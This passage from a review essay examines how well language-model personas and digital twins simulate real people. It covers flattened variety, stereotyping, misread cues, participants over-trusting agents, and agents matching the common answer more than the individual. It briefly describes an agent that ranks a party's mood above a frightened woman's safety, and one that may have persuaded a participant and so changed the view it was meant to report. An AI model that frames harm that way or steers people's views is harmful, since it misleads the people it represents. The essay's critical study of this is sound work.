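| Women | under half | 26 |

The result for white people fits the explanation well, because white Americans rarely mention their own race but others do. The six measures all use the same answers, so 23 out of 24 is weaker evidence than it sounds. The effect disappeared in narrower tasks, such as explaining whether a message was offensive, where the persona made little difference to the answers.

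The models' answers also varied less within each group than people's did on nearly every measure, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to use only three of the five possible ratings. When playing non-binary people, the models repeatedly mentioned the difficulty of having their pronouns ignored. Real participants gave more complicated accounts, including one from a person who uses both "he" and "they".

Wang and colleagues blame the flatness on the way models learn from text, which they say rewards the likelier output. That explanation is doubtful. Basic training minimises the cross-entropy

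$$L = -\sum_k p_k \log q_k$$

where $p_k$ is how often continuation $k$ occurs in the training text and $q_k$ is the probability the model gives it. This is lowest when every $q_k$ equals $p_k$, so it favours a model that reproduces the variety in the text. If 70% of writers say one thing and 30% another, a model that gives the two statements those same probabilities has a loss of 0.61, while one that gives them 90% and 10% has a loss of 0.76. The flatness more probably comes from the text itself, which may include little by the people concerned, or from later training that teaches chat models to give agreeable answers. Wang and colleagues suspect later training in the case of the GPT models, although a model trained on data without moralising answers was flatter than people too. They expect newer models to keep the fault for as long as basic training stays the same, but if the cause is later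 training, developers could fix it sooner.

All four models date from 2023, but *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) later found similar flatness. Non-binary personas described themselves in the least varied and most stereotyped language, and male personas in some of the most varied. Yet its simulated survey opinions were closest to real ones for Black personas and furthest for white ones. An agent can therefore do well on a survey and still describe itself in clichés, which a match rate wouldn't show.

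Naming an identity in the prompt also suggests that the identity explains the answer, an error that *Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants* calls essentialising. GPT-4 opened some replies as a Black woman with "Hey girl!" and some as a white man with "Hey buddy". As one remedy, Wang and colleagues replaced "Black man" with a name such as Darnell Pierre, which usually brought the answers closer to those of Black participants, but not all the way. They also made GPT-4's output more random, but it became nonsense before its answers were as varied in meaning as people's. When the aim was only to collect a wide range of ideas, personas based on hobbies and pets worked at least as well as demographic ones on most models.

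Nobody in these groups read the models' answers, so the study gives a reason to ask people about their portrayal but doesn't show what they would say. It also used one-line identity prompts, and agents built from interviews may do better. But part of the argument would apply even if the model were perfectly accurate. Relatives and carers have often spoken for autistic people and pressed for medical treatment, while autistic people wanted accommodation and less stigma. Anyone who replaces a group with a simulation is likewise deciding not to hear from it directly, and Wang and colleagues hold that this decision needs its own justification.

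### A smile at the party

P1 and P1's agent both join the conversation at the party, and both notice that the woman is smiling. P1 thinks she is afraid and smiling to avoid provoking someone, but the agent misreads the smile as a sign that she is at ease.

Joining in is sensible, but the agent's rationale for it has another fault. The agent says that joining in "keeps the evening friendly", which puts the mood of the party above the woman's safety. This framing is unsafe because a host who took it as advice would judge an intervention by whether the evening stayed pleasant, and might fail to help a frightened woman because she was being polite.

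The matching choice hides both faults because option B suits either reading. Someone might join the conversation to get between the man and a woman who is afraid of him, or to enjoy a lively chat. A change in the story would separate the two readings. If the man offered to drive the woman home and she agreed, still smiling, P1 would probably find a reason to stop her leaving with him, while the agent might say good night to them both.

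Coding the reasons would reveal some of this, but it wouldn't show that the framing is unsafe. P2, a real guest, also said that joining in keeps the evening friendly, so coders would list the phrase as an ordinary reason. P2's agent would be right to give that reason, and would be less like P2 without it. Researchers therefore need to record accuracy and harm separately. Someone studying why bystanders act would keep the phrase with a warning, while someone writing a training leaflet for bar staff would leave it out.

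### How to collect the corrections

A procedure that catches both kinds of fault could go as follows.

1. The participant reads the scenario, chooses an option and explains the choice. They also list the details that mattered and what each one meant to them, before seeing anything from the agent.
2. The agent answers the same questions, and the researcher saves its answer unedited.
3. The participant reads the agent's choice and rationale and marks each detail. *Noticed* means that the agent understood it as the participant did, *misread* that the agent mentioned it but took it differently, and *missed* that the agent left it out. Details that only the agent mentioned need a separate mark, since an agent can also go wrong by caring about things the person ignored.
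4. The participant underlines any wording that could cause harm if somebody acted on it, and says who could be hurt and how.
5. The participant proposes a correction.
6. The researcher revises the persona and puts new scenarios to the participant, the original agent and the revised agent. The participant again answers without seeing what the agents chose. The correction has helped if the revised agent comes closer to the participant than the original does.

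P1's form might look like this.

| Detail | What it meant to P1 | What it meant to the agent | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| The man keeps pressing her | He could turn violent if confronted | He could turn violent if confronted | Noticed |
| The woman is smiling | She is afraid | She is at ease | Misread |
| P1 knows her | A friend needs help | Not mentioned | Missed |

The agent is hardly at fault for missing the detail, because the scenario never said that the bystander knew the woman. P1 imagined her as a friend. The remedy is to rewrite the scenario so that everyone pictures the same relationship. The researcher would not have discovered the need for this change from P1's choice.

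A correction is also more useful if it states a general rule. "I take a fixed smile under pressure as a sign of fear" can help the agent with other answers, while "She is afraid" repairs only one. But a general correction can go too far. Fell's agents kept supporting a social tariff (cheaper energy for people who struggle with their bills), so he added to one agent's description that the participant preferred other kinds of help. In a later scenario involving such a tariff, that agent opposed the proposal, but the participant was neutral.

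P1 is also not the person most at risk from the unsafe framing. Someone who has been in the woman's position may spot dangers that a bystander overlooks, so the people who could be harmed should check the wording too, even if no agent plays them.

### Noticing a detail and understanding it

Few tests of agents include questions about cues. One exception, in *LLMs are Introvert* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), is based on the psychological theory of social information processing. The theory divides a reaction to other people into stages: taking in cues, interpreting them, settling on a goal, thinking of possible responses and evaluating them. In the test, 200 people and 200 agents were given five stories about school life, such as finding photographs of a party to which all one's friends were invited, and answered 13 questions about each story on a five-point scale.

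People's answers about taking in the cues covered the whole scale, while the agents' stayed near the middle. The agents' answers at different stages also correlated with each other far more strongly than people's did. Most of the agents' correlations were above 0.6, and the one between threatening the other person and trying to hurt them reached 0.86. A person can feel insulted and still want to get along with whoever insulted them, but whether an agent took offence mostly predicted the rest of its reaction.

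This suggests that a misread cue would do more damage in an agent than in a person, since the error would carry through to the goal and the response. But the test barely measures how respondents take in cues. Its only question on this asks whether the respondent would need more information to decide why the event happened, which doesn't show what they noticed. The three questions on interpretation ask how rejected, disrespected or angry the respondent would feel. A better version would ask what the friend's silence meant. The agents also weren't copies of the 200 people, so the test cannot identify cases where an agent misunderstood something that its human counterpart understood. When Zhang and colleagues built agents that worked through the stages in order, the agents' stances in simulated Reddit discussions came closer to the real ones, with F1 rising from 0.626 to 0.745. The new design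 also changed the agents' memory, so the stages may not account for all of the improvement.

Experiments that add or remove a single cue give clearer evidence. *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) turned 15 studies of people into 30 tests for agents. One test repeats an experiment in which people disclosed more about themselves when a website linked to its privacy policy. The researchers gave some agents a persona describing their general attitude to privacy and others a persona written for the situation.

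| Persona | False information, no policy link | False information, policy link shown |
|---|---|---|
| General attitude to privacy | 99–100 of 100 | 99–100 of 100 |
| Written for the situation | 100 of 100 | 21 of 100 |

Agents with the general persona distrusted every website, so the link made no difference. Nobody could tell from their choices alone whether they had overlooked the link or had seen it and thought it meant nothing, but their rationales pointed to blanket distrust. Agents with the other persona mentioned the link and said it made them comfortable giving their real names.

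The second persona looks like the better simulation, and Li and colleagues describe its result as close to the published effect. But a model wrote these personas to bring out traits relevant to the decision, which may have directed the agents' attention to the cue. The score for behaviour also increases with the size of the effect, regardless of its accuracy, because it depends only on the ratio between the two conditions in the simulation. A simulated ratio of 1.4 scores about 54 out of 100 even if the ratio among people is also 1.4, while a simulated ratio of 100 scores full marks.

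The same style of persona failed on another cue. People in the original study revealed more on a casual-looking quiz than on a professional-looking survey. Some agents with personas written for the situation did the opposite, because they worried about who was behind the quiz and trusted the survey's official look. They noticed the page's design but misread it, much as a model in the sunscreen study by Pandey and Jajoo treated plant-based ingredients as a selling point for a woman who doubted them. A persona that helps with one cue can therefore hurt with another. These tests also compare whole populations, so they cannot show which individuals an agent has misunderstood.

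Some misreadings have no visible effect at the time. In the game-town experiment by Gao and colleagues, the model and the human annotators agreed least about how important a memory was. This disagreement affects which memories a character later recalls, but nobody could have seen it by watching the characters. The researchers found it only because they asked about each step.

### What readers find wrong

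In *HUMANLM*, Wu, Choi and colleagues (2026) had people compare an agent's words with their own. They trained a small model to work out a user's beliefs, goals, values, emotions, stance and manner of communicating before writing a reply. Each of 111 participants answered questions about themselves, which the researchers used to make a profile, and then wrote a reply to a Reddit post about a personal problem. After that, they saw three simulated replies in random order and rated how similar each was to theirs.

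The trained model's reply was the most similar for 41.4% of participants, against 30.6% and 27.9% for two simpler versions. With three replies, chance would give 33%, and the 95% interval for 41.4% is about 33% to 51%. The win rate alone is therefore weak evidence, but the trained model also scored higher on similarity in paired tests. Participants said it better matched their stance and main considerations and left out secondary points they didn't care about, which are qualities a person can recognise without a codebook.

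The absolute quality of the replies is less clear. The paper gives two figures for the share of participants who found the trained model's reply at least mostly similar to their own, 55.9% and 68.6%. The lower one is more likely to be right, because 62 of 111 people is 55.9% and no whole number out of 111 gives 68.6%. Either figure needs to be compared with how participants would rate replies by other humans. Many people give similar advice about a family quarrel, so a stranger's reply might have seemed mostly similar too.

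Readers who know a group well can find other kinds of fault. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Inspectable LLM-Simulated Participants for Qualitative Interview Rehearsal*, gave 21 researchers a tool for practising interviews on simulated participants before meeting real ones. The researchers found the answers plausible but too complete, articulate and cooperative. One said that the agents "covered everything", so follow-up questions were hardly needed, whereas real people reveal things bit by bit. Nine of the 21 complained that the interviews were too easy or lacked realistic difficulty. A researcher who works with Deaf and hard-of-hearing people found the agents' language too advanced to practise the rephrasing that such interviews need. Following the tool's instruction to be hesitant, one agent began every answer with "um".

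None of this would lower a score for choices or reasons. An answer that gives the right reason in a perfect paragraph gets full marks, even if the interviewer comes away believing that a badly worded question works. However, the critics in this study were users of the simulation, not the people simulated. They could say that the agents were unlike the interviewees they had met, but not whether any agent was unlike a particular person.

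Readers can also be unfair to a simulation. One of the researchers ignored a surprising theme in the answers because it came from an AI, although the same theme from a human would have been worth pursuing.

### Who has flagged harmful wording

Few studies have asked people to mark harmful wording in simulations of themselves or their own community. The nearest example is *Understanding Down Syndrome Stereotypes in LLM-Based Personas* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which tested Persona-L, a system that creates personas of people with Down syndrome. The ten participants, who were family carers and professionals such as speech therapists, each created three personas, talked with one of them and marked any statements that seemed stereotyped. They then switched on an automatic detector, said whether they agreed with its flags and suggested other phrasings.

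Many of their objections were about tone. The personas were cheerful about everything, which one carer said "simplifies the range of emotions" of a person with Down syndrome. Their speech was also too polished. The same carer confirmed that her stepbrother likes to help with cooking, as the persona did, but said that he would never announce it like the persona and would just jump up when somebody suggested it. Carers also found a stereotype in the menu for creating personas, where the highest age was 40. The designers had set the limit because their data stopped there, but to the carers it implied that people with Down syndrome die young.

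The automatic detector is a poor replacement for such readers. It reached an F1 score of 99% on stereotypes about Down syndrome, but it learned them from 30 sentences and about 500 more that GPT-4 generated from those, so the score mostly reflects its ability to recognise variations on the original 30. The detector would have much more trouble finding an age limit in a menu or constant cheerfulness.

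However, no one with Down syndrome took part. Carers know a lot, but they are also outsiders of the kind whose authority Wang and colleagues question. One carer doubted that people with Down syndrome could do an ordinary customer service job without being "very high functioning", and another said that teamwork was never a strength of the people she had worked with. Someone with Down syndrome might mark those remarks as stereotypes too. Wu and colleagues hope to involve people with the condition more closely in later work.

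The excessive cheerfulness also appears in other systems. *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* (2025) found that personas become more positive the more detail a model writes into them. Fell's participants often toned down the descriptions of themselves. One, described as environmentally responsible, replied that whether they really were was "another matter".

Other studies have tested something similar. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026), people who face stereotypes rated 81 model replies and marked harmful behaviour, such as treating discrimination as a given, but the model wasn't playing those people. In *Misalignment of LLM-Generated Personas with Human Perceptions in Low-Resource Settings* (2025), answers by people in Bangladesh scored higher than simulated ones on a scale that includes credibility, empathy and likability.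 A likable answer can still contain an unsafe framing, so raters would also need to be asked what could hurt someone. There is little evidence on whether revising an agent after people flag harmful replies makes it safer or more accurate.

### When people approve of an agent that gets them wrong

Fell's study comes closest to the full procedure, and its results give reason for caution. Twelve people in Britain corrected the descriptions of themselves and responded to three scenarios about home energy. They then read their agents' responses to the same scenarios and helped to improve the agents that had answered wrongly. Later, the participants and the agents separately answered a survey with five new scenarios.

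Ten of the twelve participants strongly agreed that their agent represented their preferences well. Yet on the new scenarios, agreement between participant and agent ranged from almost none to complete. Participants sometimes chose "neither" when asked whether they supported or opposed a proposal, but the agents never did. The agents were also more likely to express strong views. On a plan to slow the charging of electric cars when little renewable power was available, whenever a participant and their agent took opposite sides, the participant opposed the plan and the agent supported it.

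The participants never saw these results. They had watched their agents improve during the interview, usually until the answers looked right, and Fell argues that this made the process an "overtrust engine". People tend to accept general statements as personal when somebody presents them that way (the Barnum effect), and to value things they helped to make. They can also prefer a thoughtful answer to their own. One participant wanted the social tariff to charge more at busy times, so that people would not "just sit and watch your TV all day". The agent pointed out that poorer households would find it hard to change their habits, and the participant then said that the agent had captured everything they wanted to express.

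That participant may have been persuaded, in which case the agent changed the view it was supposed to report. Most people have no settled opinion on energy tariffs, and Fell accepts that the later survey isn't a fixed truth for marking the agents. Some answers would differ even if people just took the survey twice. But that inconsistency wouldn't explain why the agents never chose "neither" or why their errors on car charging all went the same way. No participant could have noticed these patterns, because each saw only one agent.

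It is unclear whether taking part caused the high trust. The study had no comparison group that read the agents' answers without helping to design them, so participants may have trusted the agents because the text was fluent and reasonable. Twelve people are also too few to estimate how common the problem is.

Held-out scenarios, which aren't used to build or correct the agent, address part of the problem. If participants answer them before seeing the agent's answers, they can't adopt its view, and the researcher can't keep adjusting the agent until it agrees with them. Fell's survey did this, which revealed the gap. The researcher should then show participants the result before asking whether they trust the agent. Someone who learns that their agent got two of five new scenarios right can judge it much better than someone who has seen only the corrected answers.

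Participants may approve of an agent's answer because it is agreeable rather than because it sounds like them, and blind comparison helps control for this. For each new scenario, the participant reads two unlabelled answers, one from their own agent and one from another participant's agent that made the same choice, and picks the one that sounds more like them. If they pick the other person's agent about half the time, what they liked was not specific to them. With twelve pairs, someone guessing would pick their own agent at least ten times in only about 2% of cases, so ten would be good evidence that the participant recognises something. The researcher should first remove giveaways, such as a child's illness, so that participants can't identify their agent by a fact they supplied. The same method can compare an agent before and after a correction. If some of the answers come from people,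 it also prevents readers from dismissing an answer just because a machine wrote it.

Friends of the person simulated can also judge the agent, and they have less reason to be flattered. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) uses a Personal Imitation Game, in which a person chats with two hidden partners and decides which is someone they know. The researchers built an agent of one of the paper's authors from ten years of private messages. Friends and colleagues picked the real author over the agent in 13 of 20 rounds, and the agent over a friend imitating the author in 7 of 10. Both results are compatible with guessing. If friends could identify the author 65% of the time, a study would need about 85 rounds to have a good chance of showing it.

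The partners discussed invented emergencies, such as getting a baby elephant off the roof of a skyscraper. This kept players from asking about shared memories, but it also meant the friends were mostly judging how the author writes and thinks aloud. They could recognise the author's voice without knowing whether the author would want a car charger that slows down on windless days.

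## Does the agent predict the individual or only the common answer?

If 70% of people prefer one of two options, someone who names that option for everybody is right 70% of the time. Another person picked at random is a worse guide to what Maria will choose, because the two match only when both are in the majority or both are in the minority:

$$0.7^2 + 0.3^2 = 0.58$$

An agent can therefore predict Maria's choice better than her neighbour's choice does, even if it has no information about her. A high match rate could mean that the persona gives the model information about the individual, or that the model has learned what most people say and would answer much the same for anyone. The second kind of agent may be good enough for estimating group totals, but a clinic that wants to know which patients will miss their appointments would get nearly the same forecast for all of them.

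### Choosing between two lives

*Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) reports a result that could be mistaken for individual prediction. It analysed the choices of 2,907 American adults who read pairs of invented life stories and said which life they would prefer for themselves. In one pair, the first person has a joint income of 124,000 dollars and a stable marriage, and dies at 79. The second plays folk music with her brothers for 83,000 dollars, never marries and dies at 73. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 read the same pairs, with no persona beyond being an adult American.

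The correlation between two people's choices was 0.22. The correlation between a person's choice and the model's was 0.33, or 0.36 when the model reasoned first. Because people chose the first and second story about equally often, these correlations mean that two people agreed on 61% of pairs, while a person and the model agreed on 66%, or 68% when the model reasoned first.

Part of the model's advantage is that people are inconsistent. When they saw the same pair again four weeks later, they made the same choice 74% of the time. Abdel Haq and colleagues assume that a person answers at random with probability $\nu$ and otherwise states a fixed preference. The correlation between someone's two answers is then

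$$C = (1-\nu)^2$$

and the measured value of 0.49 gives a $\nu$ of 0.30. After removing this noise, they estimate that the average pair divides people 80 to 20, although the answers themselves divide 71 to 29.

A rule that always named the more popular story would thus match 71% of answers, more than GPT-5.4 did. A predictor that knew each person's fixed preference would match 85%, since it would miss only half of the random answers. Knowing the individual could therefore add up to 14 points, but the model achieved none of this gain. Adding the respondent's age, gender, marital status and number of children hardly improved the results, and neither did adding answers to eight questions about topics such as risk, money and long life.

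Abdel Haq and colleagues claim only that the model reveals what Americans in general prefer, and for that purpose the result is strong. They estimate that the model identifies the majority's preference in 86% to 92% of pairs, and the human results were unpublished when it answered. But it would be misleading to say that AI predicts a particular person's choices better than another person does.

Models don't always predict the common answer, either. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Synthetic Participants in Video-Based Studies* (2026), 673 people rated how stimulating short videos were, and models rated the same videos using a profile of each viewer. Agreement between people was 0.29, and agreement between a person and the matching agent was well below that, so another viewer's ratings would have predicted a person's ratings better than the agent's did.

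### Four tests that separate the explanations

An agent can achieve a high correlation, like a high match rate, by predicting the common answer. Researchers often correlate one person's answers with the agent's across many questions. An agent will do well on this if it rates honesty highly and tax rises poorly, as nearly everybody does. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, calculated this correlation for 1,567 people and their digital twins, and it averaged 0.35. When they replaced each twin's answers with the average answers of the other participants, it rose to 0.42.

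The remedy is to correlate across people, one question at a time. The average answer is then the same for everyone, so predicting it doesn't raise the correlation. The difference between the two methods may explain why, in the interview study, the demographic agents of Park and colleagues had a correlation of 0.73 with people's personality traits, although their average error was no smaller than that of predicting the sample mean for everyone. The correlation probably comes largely from predicting that most people score higher on some traits than on others.

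A shuffled control also works for match rates, and Cohen's kappa already corrects for the matches expected from random pairing. At the party, random pairing matches 46% of the guests and the correct pairing matches 50%, so only the difference of four percentage points could reflect anything about the individuals.

Researchers can also run an agent with no persona to see how the model answers when it has no information about the person. If adding 500 facts about Maria hardly raises the score above that agent's score, little of the score comes from those facts.

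The last test is to train a conventional statistical model on other people's answers to the question, using the same information about each person that the persona contains. If this model also does badly, the persona probably lacks the information needed to predict the answer, and a better language model won't help much. If it succeeds where the agent fails, the persona contains the information but the agent isn't using it. The comparison favours the conventional model, as with the decision trees in the interview study.

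### Nineteen new studies of the same people

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran most of these tests on digital twins in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They invited back participants from Twin-2K-500, the dataset of Americans' answers to more than 500 questions, and 1,784 of them took part in at least one of 19 new studies. The studies measured 164 preregistered outcomes, such as willingness to share a particular article or attitudes to hiring algorithms. Each twin was GPT-4.1 prompted with all of that person's earlier answers, about 128,000 characters of text.

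The researchers measured accuracy by distance, so a near miss counts for something:

$$\text{accuracy} = 1 - \frac{\text{average distance between the person's answer and the twin's}}{\text{length of the scale}}$$

A twin that answers 6 when the person answered 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 scores 0.83. The correlations in the table are calculated across people, separately for each outcome.

| What the model knew | Accuracy | Correlation |
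|---|---|---|
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| All earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

An accuracy of 0.748 is only 0.119 higher than random answers score. Giving the model the complete record raised accuracy by 0.014 over giving it no persona, and by only 0.002 over giving it the demographic facts, a difference that could be chance. The correlation did rise, so the extra answers helped the model predict who would score higher than whom. But a correlation of 0.197 accounts for only about 4% of the variation between people. The agent with no persona had a correlation above zero because some participants saw different versions of a question, and its answers varied with the version.

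Peng and colleagues illustrate how the correlation can improve while accuracy doesn't. Two people with similar demographics rate their lack of control as 2 and 4 out of 7. Demographic agents answer 3 for both, and full twins answer 3 and 5. All four answers are one point off, but only the full twins put the two people in the right order. A charity could use such twins to decide whom to approach first, but not to predict how much anyone will give.

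### Five distortions

Peng and colleagues then looked for patterns in the errors and described five:

1. **Too little individuality.** The twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. With every scale set to run from 0 to 1, the twins were 0.175 away from agents with no persona, and 0.252 away from the people they played.
2. **Stereotyping.** The twins were closer still to agents that knew only the person's demographics, at a distance of 0.132.
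3. **Uneven representation.** Accuracy was higher for people with more education, higher incomes, and moderate politics and religious attendance.
4. **Ideological bias.** The twins trusted other people more than their human counterparts did and were more willing to pay taxes for healthcare. They also accepted hiring algorithms more readily.
5. **Excessive rationality.** The twins tended to answer factual questions perfectly. In a new experiment they didn't favour the default option as people did, but they strongly favoured it in a famous published one, probably because the model had met that result in training.

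The distances behind the first two distortions are weaker evidence than they seem. People's answers contain noise that no twin could predict, while two agents running on the same model share its tendencies, so even a good twin's answers might be closer to another agent's than to its own person's. The third distortion may also come partly from the people, since some groups repeat their own answers less consistently. In Park and colleagues' interview study, the best agents' accuracy differed by 2.7 percentage points between education groups, and participants' own consistency differed by 3.5 points.

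To find out whether the low correlations came from the model or the persona, Peng and colleagues trained XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, on other participants' answers to each outcome. It received the same earlier answers as the twins. Even with 650 people in the training data, its correlation stayed below 0.29, so the persona seems to contain little information about these outcomes. Changing the language model didn't help much either. Among the models tried, which included GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, the highest correlation was 0.232, from GPT-4.1 with its randomness set to zero.

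The twins can still be useful to a researcher who can't run a study. They matched the correlation of XGBoost trained on about 180 people's answers, and the accuracy of XGBoost trained on about 75 people's answers.

### How much there was to predict

A correlation of 0.2 would be understandable if people's answers were mostly random. Ahn and colleagues tested this by reanalyzing Peng and colleagues' data and three other public datasets. The largest, SocSci210, contains 210 social science experiments with more than 400,000 participants and 5,998 outcomes. The main analysis uses 55,751 of these participants and 556 outcomes, all from experiments the model had not trained on.

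For each question, the researchers subtracted the average human answer from every person's answer and every agent's answer. They then correlated the remainders and squared the correlation, which gives the share of individual differences that the agents explain. They also scored a baseline that predicts each person's answer as the average of the other participants' answers.

| Dataset | Agents' accuracy | Accuracy of the average answer | Individual differences explained |
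|---|---|---|---|
| The 19 twin studies | 75.8 | 76.9 | 4.4% |
| Twin-2K-500 | 72.7 | 75.6 | 5.3% |
| American election survey | 75.3 | 76.6 | 10.8% |
| SocSci210 | 71.4 | 73.3 | 1.8% |

The accuracy measures differ between datasets, so only figures in the same row are comparable. In every row, the average answer predicts better than the agents do. But the small share the agents explain is not due to chance. When Ahn and colleagues reassigned each twin's answers in the 19 studies to someone else, the share fell from 4.4% to at most 0.04% across 10,000 reassignments.

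It may seem strange that agents with some information about individuals lose to a baseline with none. The reason is that they vary too much for how little they know. Suppose the agents have the right average, correlate with people at $r$ within a question, and vary $s$ times as much as people do. Their mean squared error, as a multiple of the baseline's, is

$$1 + s^2 - 2rs$$

which is below 1 only if $s$ is less than $2r$. For the twins with the highest correlation, $r$ was about 0.23 and the typical $s$ was 0.63, which gives 1.11. These twins would lose even if they had every average right, which they don't.

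Prediction is best when $s$ equals $r$, so the twins should have stayed much closer to the average to predict individuals well. Peng and colleagues criticize them for varying too little, which is right if the goal is to simulate a population. Agents that vary as much as people do will have larger errors than the average answer unless $r$ exceeds 0.5, so a developer with weak personas has to choose between realistic variety and small errors.

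The same conflict appears with extra training. When Peng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on participants' earlier answers, the spread of its answers rose from 63% to 93% of the human spread. But the model became worse at predicting how particular people would answer particular questions, by Ahn and colleagues' measure.

The participants in Twin-2K-500 had answered some questions twice, about four weeks apart, which allowed Ahn and colleagues to separate lasting differences from noise:

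$$\text{answer} = \text{average for the question} + \text{person} + \text{person on this question} + \text{noise}$$

The second term on the right covers a person's general tendency to give higher answers than others to most questions. The third covers particular tastes, as when someone likes jazz more than most people do but dislikes coriander. Noise made up 39% of the differences between people, the general tendency 6% and the particular tastes 55%. The twins recovered about a third of the general tendency and a tenth of the particular tastes, while a person's own earlier answer recovered 58% of the particular tastes.

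A perfect predictor could therefore explain about 61% of the differences. Unlike retest agreement, this is a true ceiling as long as the noise is unpredictable. The person's earlier answer explains only about $0.61^2$, or 37%, because it also contains noise. The ceiling may be a little too high if people remembered their earlier answers, but no plausible correction would lower it to the 5% that the twins explain.

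The twins evidently didn't use all the relevant information in their personas. A ridge regression using the same records explained 15% of the differences in Twin-2K-500 and 9% in the 19 new studies, though the comparison is uneven because the regression had also learned from other participants' answers.

### A text classifier against 27 models

*LLM Agents Predict Social Media Reactions but Do Not Outperform Text Classifiers* (Bojic, Felfernig and colleagues, 2026) tests a more everyday behaviour, reacting to social media posts. The study collected reactions from 1,511 people in Serbia and had 27 language models play those people. Across five possible reactions (like, dislike, comment, share or none), the agents were right 70.7% of the time. According to *Can you out-predict the AI?*, a web page about the study, each person reacted to 56 posts, and more detailed personas barely helped. The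 choice of model mattered more, with a gap of 13 percentage points between the best and the worst.

The 70.7% means little without the share of the most common reaction, so a second test is more informative. It allowed only "like" and "dislike" and used the Matthews correlation coefficient, which corrects for chance:

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{TP \cdot TN - FP \cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

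$TP$ and $TN$ are the numbers of correctly predicted likes and dislikes, and $FP$ and $FN$ are the numbers of wrongly predicted ones. A score of 0 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The agents scored 0.29, and a conventional text classifier, which doesn't play a person, scored 0.36. The classifier counts the words in the persona and the post, gives extra weight to words that are rare elsewhere, and learns which ones go with likes.

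Bojic and colleagues conclude that the agents succeed because they have access to the text, not because they have any special ability to act as a person. That is plausible, but the classifier's better result doesn't prove it, because the classifier had trained on reactions from the study and the agents hadn't. Someone with no reactions to train on could use only the agents.

Correcting for chance also doesn't isolate the individual. Suppose 80 out of 100 people like one post and 20 out of 100 like another. Predicting "like" for everyone on the first and "dislike" for everyone on the second gives

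$$\frac{80 \cdot 80 - 20 \cdot 20}{100 \cdot 100} = 0.60$$

without distinguishing between any two people. An overall score of 0.29 or 0.36 could therefore come mostly from knowing which posts are popular. Calculating the score separately for each post would show whether anything remains.

The web page also reports that the agents correctly predicted 67.9% of reactions to positive posts but only 54.8% of reactions to negative ones. A platform using the agents to foresee a backlash would therefore be relying on their weaker predictions.

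### Customers who all want the same things

Agents can also predict many choices correctly while hardly differing from one another. *The Persona Fidelity Gap* compares simulated shoppers with about 268,000 people who reviewed products on Amazon. It represents each real person's preferences as a point in a mathematical space, then places the agents in the same space according to their responses to products.

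The agents looked accurate when scored product by product, with a rank accuracy between 0.72 and 0.85. But only 4.6% to 9.4% of real customers had an agent with similar preferences, even when the agents were built from real customers' histories. Agents within a group were also more alike than matched real customers, with a cosine similarity of 0.94 to 0.99 compared with 0.56 to 0.68.

The two results are compatible because most people prefer a good product to a bad one, so an agent can rank many pairs of products correctly without modelling the individual's taste. A shop that used these agents to choose its bestsellers might do well, but the agents wouldn't help it identify unusual products that would appeal to a small, loyal group of buyers. The gap may be somewhat exaggerated because the researchers scored the agents' replies using semantic similarity rating, which can make different replies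 look alike.

The personas with a real customer's history brought the simulated population about 30 times closer to the real one than freely invented personas did, on one measure of distance. But adding detail can also make agents less diverse, as happened in *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (2026) when personas specified more attributes. *The Chameleon's Limit* (2026) describes how agents can appear faithful to their personas by exaggerating them. If half the agents should score high on a trait and half low, the easiest way to keep their scores in the right order is to push the two groups to opposite ends of the scale.

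*Do participant-matched LLM personas approximate human survey data?* (Stojanov, 2026) tested agents modeled on 177 real people. The agents answered questions on 91 psychological measures, first with each person's demographic facts and then with their personality scores as well. Adding the scores made the variety of the answers much more realistic but improved the match with individuals only modestly.

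### Why richer personas helped in one study

The best evidence that agents can predict individuals comes from Park and colleagues' interviews. In the latest version of their paper, they respond directly to Peng and colleagues by repeating the comparison with an agent that has no persona. Agents given demographics agreed with the no-persona agent on 75% of survey answers and with the person they were playing on 61%. Agents given the interview and survey answers agreed with the no-persona agent on 64% and with the person on 73%. These agents also agreed with the person more often than with the prediction from demographics, though only by 3.6 percentage points.

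Park and colleagues measured eight distortions, and the richer personas reduced seven of them by 46% to 64%. The exception was excessive rationality in the economic games. These reductions and the agents' clear lead over the common answer suggest that the agents contained real information about individuals. But in Ahn and colleagues' analysis, digital twins with hundreds of answers in their prompts did worse than the average answer, and this difference needs explaining.

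The choice of measure explains only part of the wider disagreement. Twin-2K-500 reported that its twins reached 88% of people's own retest accuracy, while Peng and colleagues tested twins built from the same data and found that they performed poorly. When Ahn and colleagues reconstructed the Twin-2K-500 result, the twins reached 89% of retest accuracy and the average answer reached 93%. The original result therefore didn't show that the twins could tell people apart, so it doesn't contradict Peng and colleagues' finding. But this doesn't explain why Park and colleagues' agents beat the common answer even on the plain match rate.

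Using a newer model can help. Park and colleagues' interview agents improved a good deal when Claude Opus 5.5 replaced GPT-4o, but in the 19 twin studies, newer models did no better than GPT-4.1. A better model can presumably make better use of the information in a persona, but it can't supply information about the person that the persona leaves out.

The most convincing explanation is that some questions were closer than others to the information in the persona. Conventional methods without a language model show the same split. In the interview study, decision trees that used people's other survey answers did about as well as the best ordinary agents. In the 19 twin studies, XGBoost did poorly even with everything in the twins' personas. Someone's views on abortion and religion are a good guide to their views on related social questions, while personality test results are little help in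 predicting whether they would share a particular article. The interviews helped in the same way. People stated some answers outright, and what they said gave some basis for inferring the answers to about four in ten of the scored questions.

Ahn and colleagues found a similar pattern within a single dataset. On ten questions about support for policies, the particular tastes that the twins captured accounted for 13.4% of the differences between people, compared with 0.4% on 29 other questions, where people's particular tastes were nearly as stable. The economic games fit this pattern too, since a two-hour interview about someone's life, family and work may include very little about how they divide money with a stranger.

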